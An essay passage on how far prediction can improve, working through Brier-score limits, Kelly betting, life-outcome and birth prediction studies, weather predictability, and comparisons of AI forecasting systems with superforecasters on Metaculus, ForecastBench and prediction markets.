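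A dispute over Navier–Stokes shows why it is hard to establish afterwards how much humans contributed to an AI's result. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the AI's result included a human contribution that nobody had counted. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that a mere rumour about someone's project can now set off a massive AI effort to finish the problem first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising directions to themselves. This suggests that a good direction still has value, though it doesn't show how much.

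Skill at choosing questions is even harder to measure. Bloom's list required experience and taste, but nobody has compared it with one drawn up by an AI system. OpenAI's model may already be choosing some of its own problems. A fair comparison would have to wait until mathematicians could say which questions had been fruitful, and that can take decades.

Judging answers is the only job here in which human contributions are visibly documented. Experts found the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts, and Hansen's team found the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof. These are human contributions in the strict sense because they made the record more accurate than the AI's output alone. As more proofs come with Lean versions, computers will catch errors of logic, and the share of this work that only people can do will shrink. People will still have to check that the formal statement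 matches the question, unless AI systems become reliable at that too.

AI systems are not obviously reliable at checking proofs yet. The mathematician in Information Age asked ChatGPT about the October release, and it called one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination", so either the result or ChatGPT's verdict is wrong. A useful experiment would give the same unformalized proofs to mathematicians, an AI system, and mathematicians working with that system, then count the errors and false alarms of each.

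Understanding a proof takes further work, which no score measures. Bloom studied Astra's disproof of problem 1 and recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. The problem was already solved, so this added nothing to Astra's result. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them for all sorts of new things. He adds that people could also leave the understanding and the applications to AI, and then humans would no longer make this contribution either.

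## How chance limits the gain from better prediction

Much of what decides a football match happens after the forecaster has made her prediction, whereas a mathematical conjecture is true or false before anyone works on it, and there is usually a proof or a counterexample to find. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that skilled people are already near the limit that chance sets on accuracy in many fields rests on cases like the football match. Simple arithmetic shows that such a limit exists, but it is much harder to find out how close people are to it, because nobody can observe the probability of a single event.

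### The best possible score

Suppose an event has chance *p* and a forecaster gives it a probability of *f*. If the event happens, her squared error is (1 − *f*)². If it doesn't, her squared error is *f*². The Brier score she should expect is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

(Both sides multiply out to *p* − 2*pf* + *f*².) The forecaster controls only *f*. Her best choice is to set *f* equal to *p*, which makes (*f* − *p*)² zero and leaves *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.7, the lowest possible average score is 0.21. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.22 on average, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25.

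Because the formula squares the gap, small errors add little to the score. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01, and an error of 2 points adds only 0.0004. The floor also varies by question. It is 0.25 for an event with an even chance and about 0.01 for an event with a 99% chance, so a low score may only mean that the questions were easy.

The same split applies to quantities such as exam grades. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, call the two parts *irreducible error* and *learning error*. Learning error depends on the forecaster's method and on how many past cases she can learn from. Irreducible error depends only on which outcome she has to predict and which facts she can use.

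We see only the sum of the two. After an election, a forecaster learns who won but not what the winner's chance was. An average score of 0.21 could come from a perfect forecaster who answered questions with a 70% chance, or from a poor one whose questions were much easier. Good calibration doesn't separate the two either. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of New York City, which has rain or snow on about 121 days a year. Someone who forecasts a 33% chance every day is perfectly calibrated and scores about 0.22, but anyone who looks at the clouds can do better.

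### "Irreducible" given what?

If snow closes a mountain road on half of all winter days, the best forecast with no other information is 50% and the floor is 0.25. Suppose a sensor then measures the snow on the slope above. The reading is high on half of the days, when the chance of closure is 90%, and low on the other half, when the chance is 10%. The floor is now 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on both kinds of day.

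The sensor lowers the floor by almost two thirds, although the road closes as often as before. Each reading moves the forecast by 0.4 from 50%, and the gain of 0.16 is the square of that distance. In general, the floor falls by the variance of the updated forecasts, so how much a source of information lowers it depends on how often and how far that source moves the forecast.

Error is therefore irreducible only given what is known. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this when they write that better polling lowers the error. But two forecasters may also know different things on the same day. If the sensor's readings are public and only one forecaster has looked them up, her floor is 0.09 and the other's is still 0.25.

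An AI system that reads thousands of local news reports before answering could beat a human team in this way without having better judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the team can use software to read the same reports, but a program that reads and summarises news in forty languages is hardly one of the "simple automated tools" in their prediction.

### How a small edge grows

Close to the floor, the remaining gains in Brier score are small but can be worth a great deal. A bettor might be offered even money on a long series of events, so that she wins or loses what she stakes. The odds imply a 50% chance, but she picks the right side 55% of the time. Forecasting 55% for each pick gives her a Brier score of 0.2475, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Most tournaments would be too short to detect this 1% difference.

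In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much such a bettor should stake to make her capital grow as fast as possible in the long run. At even money, she should stake a fraction of her capital equal to her chance of winning minus her chance of losing, which is 10% here. Each win then multiplies her capital by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9. If she wins 550 of 1,000 independent bets, she ends up with 1.1⁵⁵⁰ × 0.9⁴⁵⁰, or about 150, times her starting capital.

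The growth is about 0.5% a bet, twice the gain in Brier score. This ratio holds roughly for any small edge at even money. The growth compounds, so it is barely noticeable over ten bets but enormous over a thousand.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The odds stay the same.** If the bookmaker paid only 90p for each pound staked, the best strategy would multiply her capital by about 3 instead of 150. Odds also tend to move against people who keep winning.
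- **Enough people take the other side.** A bettor who starts with £1,000 would be staking about £15,000 at a time by the end. One who starts with £1 million would need somebody to accept bets of £15 million.
- **The bets are independent.** If all of them depend on the same election, she has in effect made one bet.
- **She knows her edge.** If she believes that she wins 60% of the time, she will stake 20%, and after 550 wins and 450 losses she will have slightly less than she started with.

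Even if all the assumptions hold, bad luck would leave about 6% of such bettors with less money after 1,000 bets than they started with.

This makes the word "meaningfully" in Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction harder to interpret. An edge of 1% looks like a tie by the Brier score, but it could earn a lot of money for a trading firm that makes thousands of similar bets. The same edge is worth very little to a government that has to decide once whether to sign a treaty, since even a forecast of 55% instead of 50% will rarely change the decision.

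### Sport and films

A *prediction market* lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price works as a forecast of how likely the event is. Goel and his colleagues, then at Yahoo, tested how much better such markets are than simple methods at predicting more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films.

Their football model uses three numbers. It starts from 58%, the share of games that home teams win, and adds half the difference between the two teams' recent win rates. If the home team has won 10 of its last 16 games and the visitors have won 6 of 16, the home team's predicted chance of winning is 0.58 + (0.625 − 0.375)/2, or about 70%. The model ignores everything else, including injuries and the weather.

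The Las Vegas betting market was typically 13.3 points off when predicting the difference between the two final scores. The three-number model was 0.4 points (3%) worse than the market, and the average prediction of entrants in an online contest was 0.1 points worse. A forecast that assumed the usual home advantage in every game, regardless of which teams were playing, was 14.5 points off, which is not much worse than the market. In baseball, the market and the simple model had the same error to two decimal places.

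Leagues try to keep games close, for instance by capping what teams can pay their players, so sport may be unusually hard to predict. For this reason, Goel and colleagues also looked at games between a team that had been winning and one that had been losing. The markets' predictions were still only slightly better than the simple model's.

Films are easier to tell apart. Predicting the average revenue for every film gave an error of 1.90 on a logarithmic scale. A model using the number of screens and the number of people who had searched for the film online cut this to 0.69, and the market reached 0.65. Information improved the predictions a lot, but nearly all of the improvement came from two facts that anyone could look up.

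These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a team with simple tools can do about as well as anyone. They are weaker evidence that the markets had reached the limit of accuracy. To check whether the football market had overlooked anything obvious, Goel and colleagues supplemented its predictions with information about which teams were playing, and the error stayed at 13.3 points. But this rules out only simple patterns in facts that the market already had. New information, such as a daily scan of the quarterback's knee, might have made more accurate predictions possible for everyone.

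The differences are also larger than they look, because the Brier score squares mistakes. In predicting football winners, the market scored about 0.21 and the simple model about 0.22. A forecaster whose score is 0.01 above the floor is typically off by 10 percentage points. Goel and colleagues accept that small differences can add up to large advantages in gambling and high-speed trading. They think such differences seldom matter in politics, policy or business, where events are rarer and a forecast is only one of many things that can go wrong in a decision.

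### Predicting people's lives

Narayanan and Kapoor support the limit with a study that Narayanan co-authored with many others. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest that used a survey that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

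The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for losing a job. A benchmark model did almost as well with only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome. Many teams did worse than this benchmark.

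For a yes-or-no outcome, an R² of 0.05 means that the Brier score is 5% lower than if everyone were assigned the average probability. This is five times the bettor's gain over a coin toss, so it could be valuable to an insurer with a hundred thousand customers, but it gives a social worker very little idea of which family will be evicted.

The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and every team failed on the same families. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) treats these shared errors as an intrinsic limit that a change of algorithm can't remove. That may be right for this dataset, but the teams would also make the same mistakes if the data they all used lacked something important.

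Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had been wrong. One boy, whom they call Charles, went to school online, and the best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4. His actual average was 1.75, because that term he was supposed to be working in the basement but played video games there instead. When his mother found out, she moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. Another child, Bella, struggled after her father died.

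No survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded these events, so the error was irreducible at that point. Charles's mother could have reduced it once she knew about the video games. The same outcome can be almost unpredictable six years ahead and fairly easy to predict a month ahead. The interviewers also looked for questions the survey should have asked, but found no short list that would have improved the predictions much.

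Six outcomes could have been an unlucky choice. To check, in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried 484 outcomes from the same survey and trained up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were hard to predict. Some were much easier, but even for those the elaborate procedure usually did little better than a simple one. The results are provisional, because the team has so far used only half of the data and plans to repeat the analysis on the rest. The models came from common software libraries and were standard, so a newer kind of AI might predict more accurately from the same survey.

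### Estimating the limit from biology

In all these studies, the researchers inferred the limit from the forecasters' failure to do better. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) estimated this limit separately in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. They asked researchers to use data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In the first round, 147 participants worked with a survey of 1,382 people. In the second, 45 of them worked with government registers covering about 6 million people.

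The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. The best model reached 0.76 on the survey and 0.59 on the registers. On the survey, 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did, but it missed a third of those who had one.

To find the limit on prediction, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, the wish for a child and biological chance matter. A couple who are trying may conceive in the first month or the thirtieth, a pregnancy may fail, and contraception may fail. They fitted a model that was given everything except the chance events. It reached an F1 of between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

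The best predictions scored well below this ceiling, even though very different methods reached similar scores. On the registers, a language model trained on people's life histories scored 0.57, slightly less than a conventional model. We might have mistaken 0.59 for the limit of what anyone could predict if we had only the contestants' results.

The true ceiling may be lower than in the simulation, which leaves out other kinds of chance, such as an unexpected divorce or job loss. But the simulation also treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as chance. A medical test could detect some of these differences, which would raise the ceiling.

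Asking people about their plans was more useful for prediction than a large amount of other data. A model with a single variable, whether and when a person intended to have a child, scored 0.64 on the survey and beat most of the contestants' models. The registers don't record these intentions. When Sivak and colleagues tested the best register model on the people in the survey, it did worse than the best survey model, even though it had learned from about 4 million people.

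### The weather

Since the 1960s, meteorologists have studied how far ahead they can forecast the weather. The usual figure is two weeks, often attributed to Edward Lorenz, who described the "butterfly effect". *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Charney's group found that a small error in the starting conditions doubled every five days in the atmospheric model they examined, and concluded that forecasts would become useless after about two weeks.

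Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. As instruments improve, the remaining errors are in smaller features and grow faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first halving of the starting error adds five days, the next two and a half, and so on, all the improvements together can never add more than ten days. If errors of every size doubled every five days, each halving would add another five days and there would be no fixed limit.

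Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model was not suited to measuring how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. Newer simulations put the limit at 15 to 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 days for the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim got a considerably higher figure from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural network for weather forecasting. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a given day in 2020 and compared it with the weather that followed. Then they calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error and adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce it. They did this repeatedly for each of 732 starting times. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error than the originals. When they extended the adjustment to 32 days for a smaller set of dates, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and better than chance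 until day 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing how the weather turned out. Vonich and Hakim argue that the adjustments did not simply force the right answer out of the network, since they were about as large as ordinary measurement errors and formed physically sensible patterns. The numbers they could adjust also amounted to only 1.6% of the data they had to match.

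Starting a second weather model, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted conditions reduced its error after four days by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. So some of the adjustment seems to have corrected errors in the recorded weather, while much of it compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

What GraphCast can show is also disputed. Its grid is too coarse to represent single clouds, and small errors in it do not grow as fast as Lorenz's argument requires. A sceptic would say that long forecasts come easily in such a model. Vonich and Hakim answer that they checked the forecasts against the real atmosphere, so small errors may affect large weather patterns less than meteorologists have thought.

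If they are right, the accepted limit was too low by about half, but only for large weather patterns, not for rain on a particular village. Forecasters would gain nothing until someone finds a way to correct the starting conditions in advance. A year-ahead forecast, Narayanan's example of an impossible task, would still be far beyond the limit. Small errors may grow in a similar way in long-range business or political plans, but nobody has measured this as carefully.

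### Is the limit at the human level?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, accepts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that some error is irreducible, but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". It doubts that there is a single human level, because people differ so much. The best forecaster in a village will usually lose to the best in a city, who will lose to the best in the world.

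The AI Futures Project supports this with the history of forecasting. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to measure the accuracy of political forecasts, and he later identified *superforecasters*, people with some of the best records in forecasting tournaments. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus developed formulas that combine many people's forecasts, weighting some more than others. The AI Futures Project suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits in 1980, single superforecasters in 2010 and teams of superforecasters in 2020. They would have been wrong each time. The AI Futures Project compares treating today's best as the limit to seeing the fastest runner reach 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

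The history shows that earlier record holders had not reached the limit, but it doesn't show how far today's record holders are from it. Suppose the floor on some set of questions is 0.15, and the record has fallen from 0.20 to 0.17, then to 0.16 and 0.155. Every earlier record was broken, but the next forecaster can gain at most 0.005. The comparison with light assumes that the limit is far away, which is the point in dispute. In football, the best method known in 2010 was only 3% better than a method that used three numbers and some arithmetic.

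Some of the progress may also have come from better information rather than better forecasters. A team in 2020 had the internet and far more polls than a pundit in 1980, and both reduce the lowest error a forecaster can achieve. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to give a modern team only the information the pundit could have had, which is hard when the team remembers how things turned out.

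The AI Futures Project concede that there may not be much room left in forecasting and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both sides accept that there is a limit, and neither has measured it for political events. Of the studies above that compare simple and complex predictions, only the one on births has an independent estimate of the ceiling:

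| Task and measure | Simple method | Best method | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, typical error in points (lower is better) | 13.7 | 13.3 | None |
| Film revenue, error on a log scale (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.65 | None |
| Births from the survey, F1 (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Births from the registers, F1 (higher is better) | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

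The births study counts against inferring a limit from a halt in progress or from everyone getting similar results. So does protein structure prediction, where experts improved slowly for two decades before AlphaFold far surpassed them. Narayanan and Kapoor need more than stagnation to show that people are near the limit, and the AI Futures Project would need more than a series of records to show that AI can go far beyond it.

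Contests can show that human forecasters are above the floor, but not that they have reached it. If an AI system beats the best human team by 0.03 on the same questions, with enough questions to rule out luck, then the team was at least 0.03 above the floor for the information the system had. If they tie, both may be at the floor or equally far above it. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction easier to refute than to confirm, and makes tournaments between AI systems and superforecasters worth watching.

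Daniel Reeves, one of Goel's co-authors, takes a position between the two camps in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He thinks most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, so he expects AI to become slightly better than the best human forecasters in the next couple of years, but not much better. He doesn't think this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view, which treats forecasting as typical of real work and chess as the exception. Reeves thinks forecasting is the exception, and he expects AI to become far better than people at most things. He compares their test to pointing out that AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

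## Forecasting world events: AI systems against superforecasters

In mid-2025 a team of professional forecasters still beat the best AI systems comfortably. By late 2026 the two were too close to tell apart, and an AI system had won a forecasting tournament against hundreds of people. These results are so far consistent with both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie if people were already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, and the AI Futures Project would expect a brief tie as AI passes the human level.

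### From question to probability

Most systems in these contests are scaffolds around ordinary language models. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander tried one from the company FutureSearch. He wanted to know the chance that a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold would succeed. A forecaster needs a question with a definite answer, so he asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040.

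Within two minutes, the system had started three helper agents, read 16 websites, and begun looking into whether a new standard for cleaning indoor air could spread to ordinary homes. It then considered *base rates*, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Fifty years of work on cold vaccines had failed, and even the COVID lockdowns had only modestly reduced infections with the most common cold viruses.

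The system also broke success into steps. A product had to work, pass its trials and win approval, and then people had to use it regularly against a mild illness. A product is unlikely to complete every step. If each of the four had an even chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing them all would be about 6%.

The answer, 7%, took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because all three may have relied on the same evidence and nobody will know the outcome until 2040.

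Many systems make several forecasts and combine them. Cassi AI's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final number. A simpler method is to take the median, which limits the effect of outliers. If five attempts give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the median is 7%, whereas the 30% forecast pulls the average up to about 11%.

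Builders can also refine a system by giving it a snapshot of old data, asking about events that have since happened, changing the instructions and trying again, according to Hindustan Times. Human forecasters cannot do this because they would remember the outcome. But the outcome may already be in the model's training data, so contests about future events provide better evidence of its skill.

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, so an AI system that only matched their accuracy would still be useful. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes Autocast, a Metaculus tool that people can use to forecast almost any question.

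### Bots against Metaculus's professionals

Metaculus compares AI with people at forecasting. Its leaderboard gives the major language models the same short prompt and scores their forecasts. In February 2026, it projected that models could overtake the combined forecast of its community by April and its Pro Forecasters, who are chosen for their excellent records, by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

By May the best models were close to the community's level, according to Astral Codex Ten. But the leaderboard leaves out specialised scaffolds, which Metaculus had estimated improve results by about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Allowing for scaffolds, Alexander estimated that the best systems scored about 31 points in July, compared with 36 for the Pros. Models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so he expected them to catch up in about six months.

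Metaculus also compares a team of ten Pros directly with a team of ten bots, chosen for their results on other questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the early 2026 comparison, in which the teams answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices. The Pros had three days for each question, saw each other's forecasts and could discuss them. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing what the Pros had said. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

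The score for a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability),

where both probabilities are the ones the teams gave to what actually happened. Negative scores mean that the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 60%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 49%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
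| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

(The last interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.)

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the bots thus closed almost the whole gap with the Pros, earlier than expected from the leaderboard. In spring the Pros still did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. The summer result is even closer to zero, but its interval is wide enough to allow a lead of about six points for either side.

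Individual Pros still have an advantage over individual bots, but it is shrinking. Nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. The choice of bots also matters, just as it matters whether a human team is made up of superforecasters or average forecasters. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

### The Metaculus Cups

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Entrants can revise their forecasts, and those who stay closest to the right answer for longest get the most points. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third.

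During the summer Cup, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win it and a 95% chance that a bot would win a Cup before 2030. On 5 September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth. The 15% may still have been a reasonable forecast, because events with that probability happen about one time in seven.

Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning bot. He estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, Hindustan Times reports, and he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Much of the skill therefore probably comes from the language models that anyone can rent. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, found that more complex designs did not necessarily perform better.

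A single Cup is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. Suppose an AI system's Brier score is truly 0.01 better than a person's, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. That figure is plausible (two forecasters who usually differ by 15 percentage points on events with an even chance would produce it). Over 50 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√50, or 0.021. This is about twice the AI's edge, so the better forecaster would finish behind the other in about a third of Cups.

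For the edge to equal the usual 95% margin of error, the number of questions has to be

(1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860.

At three Cups a year, this would take almost six years. Even then, a test would have only a 50% chance of detecting the edge, and raising that to 80% would require nearly 1,800 questions. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Several questions about one war or the price of oil provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

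With hundreds of entrants, the winner of a Cup has probably been lucky as well as skilled. When Alexander looked at the interim results of the summer Cup, only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were still in the top ten, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. The entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls the Cups "exhibition results" in Telling the Future (2026), but he still thinks they matter. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and he has now changed his mind.

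### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

The case for parity also draws on ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from series such as share prices and interest rates. The other half are *market questions*, taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets such as Polymarket. Market questions more often require judgement about events without a close precedent.

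In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, Cassi's, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table. The institute said that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that its comparison became less reliable over time because the human forecasts dated from 2024.

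Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*, an independent reanalysis, that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day, 21 July 2024. The AI systems of 2026 answered different questions. To make market questions comparable, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's score. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.1003, which is 0.0173 better. Cassi's system was 0.0220 better than the market on the questions it answered.

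These two figures differ by less than 0.005, and comparing them assumes that markets were equally hard to beat in both periods. Markets may have become harder to beat if AI systems now trade on them, in which case ForecastBench would understate how much AI has improved.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the comparison worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in. Experiments have shown that teams forecast better than individuals. ForecastBench takes the median of the group's forecasts, which removes some individual errors, but the group's members could not correct each other's reasoning as Metaculus's Pros can.

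The company also suspects that AI systems partly copy the market. ForecastBench shows entrants a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. But the superforecasters saw market prices too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". Copying also can't explain the top scores, because Cassi's system and the superforecasters both seem to have added a little information to the market price. Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, but Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

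*Not So Fast* also describes a test by the *Financial Times* on interest rate decisions by the US central bank. An AI system relied heavily on the market's forecasts and did about as well as the market. Superforecasters did better, for instance by giving the September 2025 cut a probability of 100% when the market was in the low 90s. They may be skilled at seeing where a market is too cautious, but the bank makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so an overconfident forecaster could also score well for some time before being wrong.

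### People who use the same systems

ForecastBench and Metaculus use different human baselines. ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, when language models were much weaker forecasters than people, so they are fairly close to people with "simple automated tools", the baseline in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. De Neufville reports that the best human forecasters of 2026 already use AI to find information and check their analysis. Metaculus's Pros are therefore probably tool-augmented humans in the fuller sense, though it is unclear how much AI contributes to their scores. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as both groups.

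To measure the human contribution, somebody would have to give a team of superforecasters a system such as Cassi's and compare the team with the system alone. Less direct evidence comes from a study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Those with a GPT-4 Turbo assistant were 24–28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker assistant. The assistant helped even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. But the participants were ordinary people, who had more to gain from help than superforecasters do.

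A small pilot study used questions from a real-money prediction market to examine whether skilled people gain more from AI. Its conclusion is its title, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026). Some of its groups were very small, and its author presents it as preparation for a larger trial. If the result holds up, superforecasters could be among the people who make the best use of the same AI.

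Forecasters also have an option that doctors choosing a diagnosis lack, because they can average their answer with the AI's. Suppose the AI is typically 10 percentage points away from the true probability and the person 15. These errors add 0.01 and 0.0225 to their Brier scores. If the two make unrelated errors, averaging the forecasts reduces the added error to

(0.01 + 0.0225) / 4 ≈ 0.008.

The team then beats the AI even though the person is clearly the worse forecaster. But if the person's errors and the AI's have a correlation of 0.5, the average forecast has an added error of about 0.012, and the AI would do better alone.

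The gain therefore depends on people and the AI making different errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompts meant to encourage this, such as telling a model to predict whether people's forecasts are too high or too low and then adjust its own in the opposite direction. Doing research with AI may reduce the gain, since people are likely to pick up its mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd less accurate.

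The same review cites a large field experiment on forecasting demand in shops, where human intervention helped only in some situations. AI did best without it when uncertainty was high and the forecast covered a short period. Retail demand is very different from geopolitics, but most tournament questions also cover short periods.

Even very good edits to AI forecasts would be hard to recognise. Suppose an expert always knows the true probability and corrects a forecast that is 5 percentage points off. On a question with an even chance, this lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0025, and detecting the improvement would take more than 1,500 such questions. Companies that employ people to review AI forecasts may therefore not know for years whether the reviews are worth the expense.

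Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, and the company keeps people involved in all its client work. It says language models have not matched its superforecasters in that work, though it admits the sample is small. De Neufville thinks the question now is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to favor more supervision, and Preseen, which de Neufville works with, has a reason to favor less.

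People can still help by reaching information that the AI can't. De Neufville notes that AI systems have trouble with some web pages that people can read easily, which should be simple to fix. But AI systems can also use sources that most people can't. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

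### Thirty-five dollars on Kalshi

Some AI forecasters have made money by betting. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, turned $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. His gain, equivalent to doubling his money about every two weeks, was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch started with $100,000 and made 6% between June and September.

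Another seven months at Summer's rate would have brought him over $100 billion. Alexander asked the founder with the winning account whether he could do it again, and he said no. Kalshi has a limited amount of easy money, his AI had already taken it, and other people with similar systems had begun to compete for what was left.

A mispriced prediction market usually earns little for the person who finds it, because she may be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before her own bets correct the price. People who beat these markets can spend hours looking for one such opportunity, while an AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

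The profits show that some prices were wrong and that AI could find them, but not that it forecasts better than superforecasters, who might have spotted the same errors given the time. People also hear about the most spectacular account, while others may have tried the same thing and lost their $35.

Finance may suit AI especially well. Preseen's bot beat every human entrant in a Metaculus tournament about financial markets. Alexander's best guess in July was that bots were very slightly ahead in finance and people very slightly ahead elsewhere. Hedge funds are among the first customers. Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI systems to dominate the prediction markets soon, in which case beating the market price would increasingly mean beating other AI systems.

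### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

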